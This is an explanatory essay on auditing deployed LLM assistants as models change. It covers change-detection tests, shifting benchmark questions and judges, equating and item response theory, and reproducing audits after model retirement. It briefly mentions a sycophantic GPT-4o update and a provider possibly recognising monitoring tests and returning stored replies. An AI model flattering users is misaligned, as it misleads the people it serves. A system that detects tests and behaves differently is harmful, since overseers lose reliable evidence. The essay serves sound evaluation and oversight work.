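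*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin and others, presents a cheaper way to detect changes without log probabilities. The method sends random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer, in order to find prompts on which two words are nearly tied. A small change in the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

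Three identical replies to one such prompt would prove little, because two tied words would produce them a quarter of the time. With five prompts, the chance that tied words would produce three identical replies to each is about one in 1,000. The researchers used five prompts and three replies a day to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral, a rare case in which the provider's own records confirmed a change that outsiders had detected.

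### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these methods shows that the answers, or the probabilities behind them, have changed, but not that the assistant makes more errors or treats a group worse. At one endpoint in Chauvin's study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits words. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's distance measure accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services on programming problems. Two services can get the same problem wrong in different ways, which increases the distance without affecting accuracy.

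A test that raises no alarm is also only limited evidence that nothing has changed. If it sends "x" directly to the model, it can't detect a new instruction in the product around the model or a fault in the hospital's document store. It may also miss a change that affects only later words in the reply, such as a limit on the length of answers. A provider could recognise the test and return stored replies, although being discovered would damage its reputation.

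Providers can also make the tests harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made a one-token test impossible there. Customers could still run it through OpenAI's own interface. Some other services hide the model's reasoning, so an outsider can't see the first token.

These methods are therefore most useful for signaling when to repeat an audit. A deployer can run one every hour for a few cents or dollars a year, and can plot the results on a control chart to limit false alarms. After an alarm, the deployer can rerun its stored cases and ask experts to grade a fresh sample. Until those results arrive, it should treat its last audit as evidence about the old version.

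### Why providers change models quietly

Some unannounced changes protect users. If someone finds a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, the provider has good reason to fix the weakness first and explain later, because an early announcement could help attackers. A company making an urgent repair to a failing server may not know yet whether the repair will affect the model's answers.

Saving money is a less sympathetic reason. A provider can store each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. The provider could also send requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy. Chauvin and colleagues list both as possibilities, but they can't determine with their method which, if either, caused a given change. Providers may also regard a change as too minor to mention, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic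 GPT-4o update.

Few of these reasons justify never disclosing a change. Of the nine companies that Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested, only two had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. A provider could keep the details of a safety fix secret and still publish the date and the layer it changed. That would be enough for a deployer to compare graded answers from before and after the change. Deployers in high-stakes settings could ask for this information in their contracts, along with advance notice of non-urgent changes.

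## When the test questions change

When the people who maintain a test replace its questions, usually for good reasons, it becomes harder to tell whether a change in score comes from the assistant or the test. Even a deployer who keeps the same model for a year may be unable to compare its scores over that time.

### Why testers replace questions

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen a published question and its answer before being tested on it. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Codeforces, a programming contest website. In that research, models did much worse on problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, their success was closely related to how often the problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code.

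OpenAI worried about such leakage when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the results:

| | Original questions | June–August 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

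Leakage could explain why both models did so much worse on the recent flaws, but those flaws may also be harder to exploit. The scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

Testers also replace questions that have become too easy. If every model scores close to 100%, the test no longer shows which is safer. Sometimes testers only delete the easy questions, which also makes the test harder. OpenAI did this with a test of attempts to get around safety training, removing prompts that all its models had handled safely (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

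A test can stop resembling real use. For example, patients may start asking about a new drug that the test doesn't cover, or a guideline may change and make the answer key wrong.

### Live evaluation datasets

A live evaluation dataset is a test set whose maintainers regularly add, remove or replace questions. LiveBench takes many of its questions from recent maths contests, research papers, news articles and public datasets, and a program marks the answers. White and colleagues replace about a sixth of the questions each month, mainly the oldest and the easiest. They keep the new questions private for a month.

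At that pace, two releases a month apart share most of their questions, while two releases six months apart may share almost none. The categories can change too. LiveBench began with six and had seven by 2026, according to *Position* (2026). Because the overall score is an average of the category scores, adding a category can change a model's score even if its answers to the old questions stay the same.

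*LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new programming problems. Each has a release date, so a tester can limit scoring to problems released after a model's training data ended.

Two medical datasets use similar rules. *LiveClin* (2026) is updated twice a year from recently published case reports, and 239 physicians helped turn 1,407 reports into 6,605 questions. The best of 26 models had an accuracy of 35.7% per case, below that of senior physicians. *LiveMedBench* (2026) continually turns online medical discussions into test cases. Overall, the 38 models tested did worse on cases from after their training cutoffs. This suggests leakage, but the newer cases could also be harder. A better check is to give the same cases to two models with different cutoffs and see whether the drop moves with the cutoff.

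### Tests drawn from live traffic

A provider can also build a test from its users' conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the replies that broke its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document about safety tests published with the model, forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

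OpenAI compared the two models on simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, which keeps a change in users from being mistaken for a change in the model. But everything before the last reply came from a conversation with GPT-5.5, and a person talking to the new model might have written different messages. The sample also left out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

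OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed its simulation method so much between releases that it could not fairly check the forecasts against what happened.

### OpenAI's production benchmarks

OpenAI's main published safety test has changed repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that recent models handled the company's standard set of forbidden requests almost perfectly. It therefore introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, made of longer conversations modelled on real use. These are the main changes since then:

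- **October 2025:** OpenAI added tests on mental health and on emotional reliance on the chatbot.
- **March 2026:** It began to report challenging prompts and representative prompts separately, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes.
- **July 2026:** It merged "hate" with "harassment" and renamed "violence" as "gore".
- **September 2026:** It described the main measure as the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

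The company's advice on comparing scores has become stricter. In 2025 it warned that an older model's scores might "vary slightly" from those published at launch. By July 2026 it said that scores from outside the current table "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders and datasets change.

Outsiders can do little to work out what changed. The software developer Simon Willison complained in 2025 that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about the test beyond the names of its categories.

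The choice of challenging prompts also affects comparisons, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so another model of the same quality would get some of the cases right and appear better. OpenAI acknowledges a related effect in a newer test of Astra, where it expected earlier models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

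### Splitting a change in score

Suppose a hospital's old model scored 84% on last year's questions, and its new model scores 80% on this year's. The assistant seems to have got worse. But the hospital kept the old questions, and the new model scores 88% on them:

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 84% | not tested |
| New model | 88% | 80% |

The total change is the model's change on the old questions plus the new model's change between question sets:

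(new model, new questions) − (old model, old questions) = [(new model, old questions) − (old model, old questions)] + [(new model, new questions) − (new model, old questions)]

80 − 84 = (88 − 84) + (80 − 88) = 4 − 8 = −4

The model gained 4 points, and the questions became 8 points harder for it.

If the hospital had deleted the old questions, it could still run the old model on the new ones, as long as the provider still offered that model. Without the old questions or the old model, the hospital has only the two scores, 84% and 80%. The new model could be 4 points better on questions that are 8 points harder, or 10 points worse on questions that are 6 points easier. Testing it on thousands more new questions would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't show whether the model had improved.

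How far one model outscores another can depend on the test questions. Astra scored 21.5 points above Sol on the original ExploitBench and 27.5 points above it on the recent version, partly because the maximum score of 100% limited Astra's lead on the original. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting a lead should say which set of questions they used.

OpenAI's system cards show how misleading a direct comparison can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores at launch, and the July 2026 card lists the same model again beside GPT-5.6 Sol:

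| Share of replies that were not unsafe | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 86.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 89.5% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| Violence, later renamed gore | 93.0% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

Sol's score for illicit behaviour is 12.7 points better than the November figure, but 0.3 points behind the older model's score in the July table.

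For gore, the older model's score fell by 13 points, although OpenAI describes the new name as "not a change in the underlying evaluation". The decimals suggest that the set of conversations changed at some point, since all the November gore scores fit a test of 129 conversations and all the July ones fit a test of 65. If the July test had 65 conversations, the further drop from 80.0% to 70.8% amounts to six conversations and could be chance.

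The model may also have changed, because OpenAI reruns the latest version of each older model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 60.4% on gore in its original version, 79.7% in its May version and 82.7% in its June version.

### When the judge changes too

A new model judge adds a third term. Suppose the hospital's old judge gives the new model 80% on the new questions, but a new judge gives the same answers 77%. The published score falls from 84% to 77%, and the change splits like this:

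−7 = 4 (model) − 8 (questions) − 3 (judge)

The hospital can measure how much of the score change came from the new judge by having both judges grade the same stored answers, even if the old model and questions are gone. It must do this while the old judge is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to one model version during a study because the provider restricted it.

A new scoring rule, like a new judge, can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 64.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations. The main figure for GPT-5.1 in the July 2026 card is 50.9%, because OpenAI had begun to deduct points for long answers. The card also gives the score without the deduction, 64.2%, so readers can see that the model hadn't become worse.

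### The same problem for a bias gap

A gap between groups can also change because of the questions. Suppose an assistant answers patients in standard English and in a mixture of Hindi and English:

| | Standard English | Mixed Hindi and English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old questions | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| New model, old questions | 93% | 90% | 3 points |
| New model, new questions | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

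The published gap grows from 6 points to 8 because the test questions changed, so the increase doesn't show that the new model is more biased. On the old questions, the new model halved the gap from 6 points to 3. The new questions added 5 points because they were 5 points harder in standard English and 10 points harder in the mixture. The wider gap still matters, because patients may really be asking such questions, but going back to the old model would probably widen the gap further.

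New York's annual hiring audits are an extreme case of this problem. The applicants serve as the test questions and differ each year, so a change in the impact ratio can reflect a change in the tool, the applicants or both.

### Anchor questions and equating

Schools and examination boards have dealt with changing questions for decades. They can't reuse a whole exam, because students remember or share the questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applies their methods to AI. It explains the basic difficulty, which is that the same score on two different sets of questions can represent different levels of ability.

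One remedy is to keep some questions, called anchors, unchanged in every release of the test. If the old model got 84% of the anchors right and the new model gets 88%, the new model has probably gained about 4 points, even if the other questions changed.

A handful of anchors is not enough. Suppose the new model corrects the old model's errors on 10% of the anchors and makes new errors on 6%. With 200 anchors, the 95% margin of error on the 4-point gain is about 5.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The hospital would need about 380 anchors to reduce the margin to 4 points.

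Equating uses this kind of overlap to convert scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. In the simplest case, the tester runs several reference models on both versions. If they average 78% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, with the same spread, the tester adds 8 points to every new score, and the hospital's 80% becomes 88%. If the scores are spread more widely on the new questions, the tester also has to shrink the differences:

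equated score = old average + (old spread / new spread) × (new score − new average)

With standard deviations of 6 points on the old version and 8 on the new one, a score of 80% becomes 78 + (6/8) × (80 − 70) = 85.5%.

Scores from two versions of an exam are difficult to compare because the people who sit each version are rarely equally able. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) develops a method for such unequal groups across several versions. AI testers have an easier option because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, every model can answer every question, which is seldom feasible with people.

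LiveBench's maintainers similarly tracked the models that appeared in every release. Those models' scores fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates, so the questions had become slightly harder, but their ranking barely changed. The stable ranking is reassuring, but the test changed only modestly, since the first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000.

### Item response theory

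Adding a fixed number of points treats every model alike, but a harder test does not lower every score by the same amount. Item response theory handles this by estimating a model's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. Another version adds a fourth number for lucky guesses, which matter in multiple-choice tests.

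We can use the formula to fill in the missing cell of the hospital's table. Suppose all the old questions have a difficulty of 0 and every question has a discrimination of 1. The old model's 84% then corresponds to an ability of 1.66, and the new model's 88% to 1.99. The new model's 80% on the new questions implies that they have a difficulty of 0.61. The old model should therefore score 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.66 − 0.61))), or about 74%, on the new questions. The same gain in ability raises the score by 4 points on the old questions and 6 on the new ones.

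Changing the difficulty of the test questions can also change the measured gap between groups. Suppose an assistant's ability is 2.0 on one group's questions and 1.5 on another's. If all the questions have a difficulty of 0, it gets 88% and 82% right, a gap of 6 points. If both groups' questions become harder by one unit, the same assistant gets 73% and 62% right, and the gap nearly doubles to 11 points.

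Testers can apply related formulas to a judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats variants of the judge's prompt, such as one with a typo, as exam questions and checks whether they all measure the same quality.

Estimating these numbers requires answers from many models or many earlier runs, which few deployers have. A perfect score, such as Astra's 100% on the original ExploitBench, also can't anchor a scale, because it shows that the model's ability is high but not how high.

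### How anchors fail

Anchors have to stay in use for a long time, so they have more chances to leak. Suppose the hospital's new model has seen some of the anchors in training and scores 93% on them instead of 88%. The hospital would conclude that the model gained 9 points instead of 4, and that the new questions are 13 points harder instead of 8. It would therefore attribute too much of the model's weaker score on the new questions to their difficulty.

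Keeping anchors private reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the deployer has to send the questions to the provider to test a hosted model. A contract can forbid the provider from training on them, and a deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send them at all.

Anchors can also mislead if a question is unusually hard for one group. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when two groups have the same overall ability but one does worse on a particular question. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for this between families of AI models. A test with many questions that happen to suit one company's models will favour that company.

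The study builds a smaller set from the questions that show little of this effect. It selects them using models from half of the companies and scores models from the other half, so the selection cannot be fitted to the models it ranks. It weights the questions to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, so if it keeps 10 of the 40 questions in a category, each one counts four times. The study uses these questions to check the ranking and distinguishes them from anchors that link one release to the next.

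Dropping such questions makes sense when the groups are competing models, but it can be a serious mistake when they are users. An exam board may drop a mathematics question that is harder for students from one region because its wording tests something else. But if a hospital's assistant fails when a patient mixes Hindi and English, a bias audit should find that failure. The hospital should keep the questions that reveal it and have anchors for each group, with independently checked answers.

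### Frozen and live tests

A frozen test is better for deciding whether to switch models. Both models answer the same questions, so small differences are easier to detect, and experts have to write the answers only once. But its scores become less informative with age. HealthBench is just over a year old, and OpenAI believes that leading models are close to the limit of what it can measure. The company recommends a newer test for clinicians' uses, HealthBench Professional. These are the scores after the deduction for length:

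| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2% | 51.8% | 60.5% |

Scores rose 14 points on the newer test but did not improve on the older one. OpenAI says that gains on the newer test predict gains on its other, unpublished tests much better than gains on the older one do. Alternatively, the models may have improved at clinicians' tasks but not at answering ordinary patients. A provider also has an interest in recommending the test on which its models are improving. OpenAI published both sets of scores, which lets readers judge for themselves.

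A live test is better for estimating how often an assistant is wrong now, because its cases resemble current use and are less likely to have leaked. It is expensive in medicine, where experts have to agree on each new answer. It also gives the maintainers more influence over the result, since they choose which questions to remove. For example, replacing the easiest questions first will tend to lower scores even if users' questions haven't become harder.

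Most high-stakes deployers need both fixed and changing test questions, and they can combine them in one test. A hospital with 1,000 test cases could keep 400 as a private, unchanging core and replace 100 of the other 600 every month with cases from recent conversations. Before changing models, it would run the old and new models on all 1,000 cases. If the new model gained 9 points on the core but only 2 on the recent cases, the hospital should suspect that the core had leaked or that someone had tuned the assistant to it. When the core becomes too easy, the hospital can introduce a new one and run both for at least one release, so that it can compare scores from the old and new cores.

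In September 2026, after updating some of its alignment tests, OpenAI ran Astra on the new versions and added the results to the system card.

The hospital should also archive each release of the test, including the questions, the answer key, the judge's instructions and every model's answers. It can then compare a future model with an old one on the same questions, even after the provider has retired the old model. Some answers in the archived key will go out of date, and the hospital should leave those questions out of both models' scores.

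A small clinic may not be able to afford a hundred new expert-graded cases a month. But it can keep every question it has used, at almost no cost, and add a few dozen recent cases before each model change, which is enough to reveal a large decline in performance.

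## What it means to reproduce an audit

Models retire and test questions change, so someone who doubts an old audit may be unable to repeat it. Suppose an auditor sent 1,000 patient messages to a hospital's assistant in March and found errors in 30 of the answers, or 3%. Calling that result reproducible could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Recalculation | The same stored answers and grades give 3% again |
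| Rerun | The same messages, sent to the same model with the same instructions, give about 3% again |
| Fresh test | New messages of the same kind, sent to the same model, also give about 3% |
| Current validity | The assistant that the hospital uses today is wrong about 3% of the time |

A recalculation should match the audit exactly. A rerun may differ by a few errors because the assistant's answers vary. A fresh test may differ more because it also uses new messages. With 1,000 messages in each sample, chance alone could produce a difference of 1.5 percentage points, so a fresh test result of 4% would not contradict the audit.

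Researchers use the word "reproduce" inconsistently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Under these definitions, a second team reproduces a computer experiment if it gets the same result with the original team's materials, and replicates it if it gets the same result with materials it built itself. Neither term covers whether the result still holds, which is what a hospital usually cares about.

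A fresh test can expose a fault that a rerun would repeat, as it did when Narayanan and Kapoor tried non-prime numbers on GPT-4.

### What remains possible after a change

The table shows which claims people can still check after three common changes. A closed model is one whose weights the provider keeps private.

| | Closed model, still available | Retired closed model | Questions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
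| Recalculation | Yes, with stored answers | Yes, with stored answers | Yes, with the old answers and answer key |
| Rerun | Yes, but outsiders can't confirm that the model is unchanged | No, without special access | Only with the old questions |
| Fresh test | Yes, with the same doubt about the model | No, without special access | Yes, if the new questions are about as hard |
| Current validity | Yes, by testing today's assistant | Only by testing the replacement | Yes, but a comparison with the old score needs shared questions |

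Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tried to repeat a bias audit after a year. In the original audit, in September 2025, four models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, based on descriptions that varied only in the founder's name and university. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired two of the models. The hosting company Together AI had withdrawn a third, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the service used for the audit. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

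In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than founders from less famous ones. A year later, the same prompts produced a gap of €12,966. That drop alone could be due to the particular names in the test, but an overall change as large as the one across all nine differences the audit measured would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests. Five weeks later, GPT-4.1's gap had barely changed, while Claude Fable 5.1's had nearly doubled under the same settings. Facchini repeated each model's test only once over those five weeks, so nobody knows how much such gaps normally vary from run to run.

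The replacements had the same bias in different forms. The old DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

### How often attempts to repeat studies succeed

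Angermeir's team tried to reproduce software engineering studies presented at two leading conferences in 2024. Of 85 papers that used language models, 69 used OpenAI's, and 18 of those seemed to provide usable code and data. The team could run only five of those 18. It fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

None of the five attempts succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, so the sample is too small to show much about how often a well-documented study would succeed. The stronger finding is that 13 of the 18 seemingly complete packages could not be run. Missing files and conflicts between software versions were the most common problems. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies and were the only major obstacle specific to commercial models.

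In one of the failures, the original paper reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time on average. Most of the new runs scored between 46% and 55%. But the paper had not named the GPT-4 snapshot it tested, so the team had to guess which one to use. The gap could mean that the original result doesn't reproduce, or it could come from testing a different snapshot, and the new runs can't show which.

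Even a simple recalculation can overturn conclusions. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited his own study of eight open models. The models had read the same prompts several times and listed the rules and conditions in them, and the study ranked the models by how consistent their lists were. Sarkar examined seven claims and assumptions, and only one remained strongly supported:

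| Claim or assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Held: it stayed last in 99% of random resamples of the prompts |
| MiniMax M2.1 is the most consistent | Not supported: it stayed first in 68%, and its score came from three prompts |
| The ranking does not depend on how repeated measurements are combined | Another reasonable rule changed four of the eight models' results |
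| Results settle after a certain number of runs | 50 or 80 of 98 cases settled early, depending on how one reads a setting in the code |
| DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible | Withdrawn: the study's own 60-second time limit may have cut them off |
| A consistent answer is a correct one | Not supported: ranking by accuracy gave a different order |
| Others can rerun the study | No: the service had withdrawn four of the eight models |

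Four of the six failures came from reanalysing data that Sarkar already had. He had saved 293 raw outputs, and says half the paper would be impossible to check if he had kept only summary scores.

The study named fifteen models, including some that didn't make the ranking. By 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, ten of the models were no longer available on the service he used. That service hosts open models, so someone with enough hardware could still download and run many of them. This is one researcher's audit of a specialised study, so it cannot show how often other evaluations would fail in the same way.

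### How quickly models retire

Larger surveys suggest that rapid retirement is common. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of these mentions, the model had been retired before the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had already been retired when 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out.

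In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) searched 74,029 papers on language technology. A third of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. Only 14% of mentions of such models gave an exact snapshot, so readers often couldn't tell which version to look for.

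Providers' notice periods for retiring a model are shorter than the year between annual audits. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days, and Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after announcing the retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but in October it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Facchini found that Mistral had also given three months instead of six, and that none of the contracts he examined guaranteed a stable model.

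### What an audit record must hold

An auditor can't control when a model retires but can decide what to save:

| Item | Claims it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers and their grades | Recalculation | Others can recount the errors or grade the answers again |
| Code | Recalculation, rerun | It repeats the calculations and sends the same requests |
| Dataset release and answer key | Recalculation, rerun, current validity | Today's assistant can answer the same questions |
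| Full prompts, including the system prompt | Rerun, fresh test, current validity | A changed instruction can change the answers |
| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Rerun, fresh test, current validity | The same model can behave differently at another setting |
| Model identifier, service and date | Rerun, fresh test, current validity | They show which model to test and whether it is still in use |
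| Judge version and instructions | Rerun, fresh test, current validity | A new judge can shift scores by itself |
| File hashes | Recalculation, rerun | They reveal whether anyone has altered the files |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character gives a different code. Matching hashes let Facchini rule out the prompts as the cause of GPT-4.1's changed results. But in 2025 he did not save the model name that the service returned with each answer, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 wrote those answers is the program that requested it.

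Hashes cannot replace the answers themselves, because nobody can grade a hash. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts safety analyses and records the model, settings and input files for every run. To limit stored data, the tool normally keeps only hashes of the prompts and responses, which also protects privacy. A hospital that wants to protect privacy and still allow grading could keep the full answers under its usual access rules and give outsiders the hashes.

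Auditors should also keep the record outside the provider's own tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation dashboard and the dashboard's graders. Other parts of a service can change too. In October, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API, so an old audit program that sets the temperature now gets an error from that version, even if the model is still available.

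### Keeping old models available

Stored answers cost little to keep, but auditors can use them only for recalculation and regrading. To find out how a retired model would have treated a case they never tried, auditors need the model itself, and some providers offer limited access. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic made no such promise for other models. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

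A provider can also preserve a model's weights without offering the model to the public. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later rerun possible if the provider also keeps the software that ran the model, but an auditor still has no right to one.

A trusted holder, such as a national testing institute, could keep an encrypted copy of the model and run approved tests on it. This would protect the evidence if the provider closed or refused to cooperate. For open models, the deployer can archive the weights, which Wolfrath's team recommends for work that must stay reproducible.

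Providers have reasonable objections to keeping old models available. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. That is a good reason not to serve every old model all the time, but a weaker reason not to load one for a few days when an auditor books a test. Facchini's test of one model on one start-up took 5,400 requests, a tiny load for a large provider.

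Security is a stronger reason to limit access. Every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, and an old model may comply with dangerous requests that newer ones refuse. But an auditor needs only the model's answers, so the provider or a trusted holder can run the test under supervision. Privacy matters most for stored conversations, but the auditor can use synthetic cases or leave the real conversations with the deployer.

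### Is an unrepeatable audit worthless?

Dong and colleagues write that "a claim whose experiments cannot be reproduced is beyond re-examination". They don't call such claims worthless, but someone could build that conclusion from four premises:

1. An audit has value only if people other than the auditor have good reason to believe it.
2. They have good reason to believe it only if someone can check it.
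3. Checking an audit means running it again on the same model.
4. Once the model has changed or retired, nobody can do so.

Outsiders need to be able to trust an audit, especially when the employer or supplier being audited pays the auditor. The auditor's reputation is some reason to believe a result, but it is a poor substitute for evidence. Most closed models also become unavailable, often within a year or two of an audit.

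The argument fails because an audit can be checked without rerunning it. Sarkar found most of his study's faults by examining saved data, and a second team of physicians can regrade stored answers long after the model becomes unavailable. But if an auditor invented answers or dropped the bad ones, the remaining files might still look consistent. A second auditor could guard against this by repeating a random part of the test while the model is still available. An audit that nobody repeated and that left no raw answers has almost no value as public evidence, however carefully the auditor worked.

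### Audits as dated inspections

An audit can describe one version of a model on one day, much as a vehicle inspection describes a car's brakes on the day of the test. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". If GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders by €16,950 in September 2025, that remains true of the model at that date even after the provider retires it.

An audit result may still be needed after the tool has been replaced. An applicant who sues over a March 2026 rejection has to show how the tool behaved then, and a test of its replacement would be weaker evidence. The employer should therefore keep the audit record for as long as such claims are possible, even after it stops relying on the audit.

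The finding should no longer be treated as a description of today's assistant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of leading AI companies, proposes that assurance remain valid only while its assumptions hold, and suggests time limits or automatic downgrades after important changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that the size of a reassessment should match the significance of the change. A corrected typo in the system prompt might need only a rerun of stored cases, while a new model would need a new audit.

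A deployer can't react to a change it doesn't notice, so an audit finding also needs a fixed end date. No study supports a single period for every assistant, but Facchini's results suggest that a year is too long for a hosted model unless the deployer also monitors it. Very short periods could make audits unaffordable for a small clinic or reduce them to a formality.

In all 16 of Facchini's runs, across five providers, elite founders received more money. So when a deployer replaces a model known to be biased, it should assume that the new one may share the bias until a test shows otherwise. It should not carry over a clean result in the same way, because the new model may have faults that the old one lacked.

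An audit report could state these limits on its first page. For the hospital's assistant, it might say that the 3% error rate applies to one snapshot, one system prompt and one document store, on messages like those received in March. The finding would lapse after six months, or sooner if any of these changed significantly or monitoring raised a confirmed alarm. The hospital would then return to closer human review until it had new results.

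The best time to get those results is during the provider's notice period, while both models are available. The hospital can send the same cases to each and have the same experts grade the answers. A deployer still using GPT-4.1 has until 14 January 2027 to do this through OpenAI's standard service.
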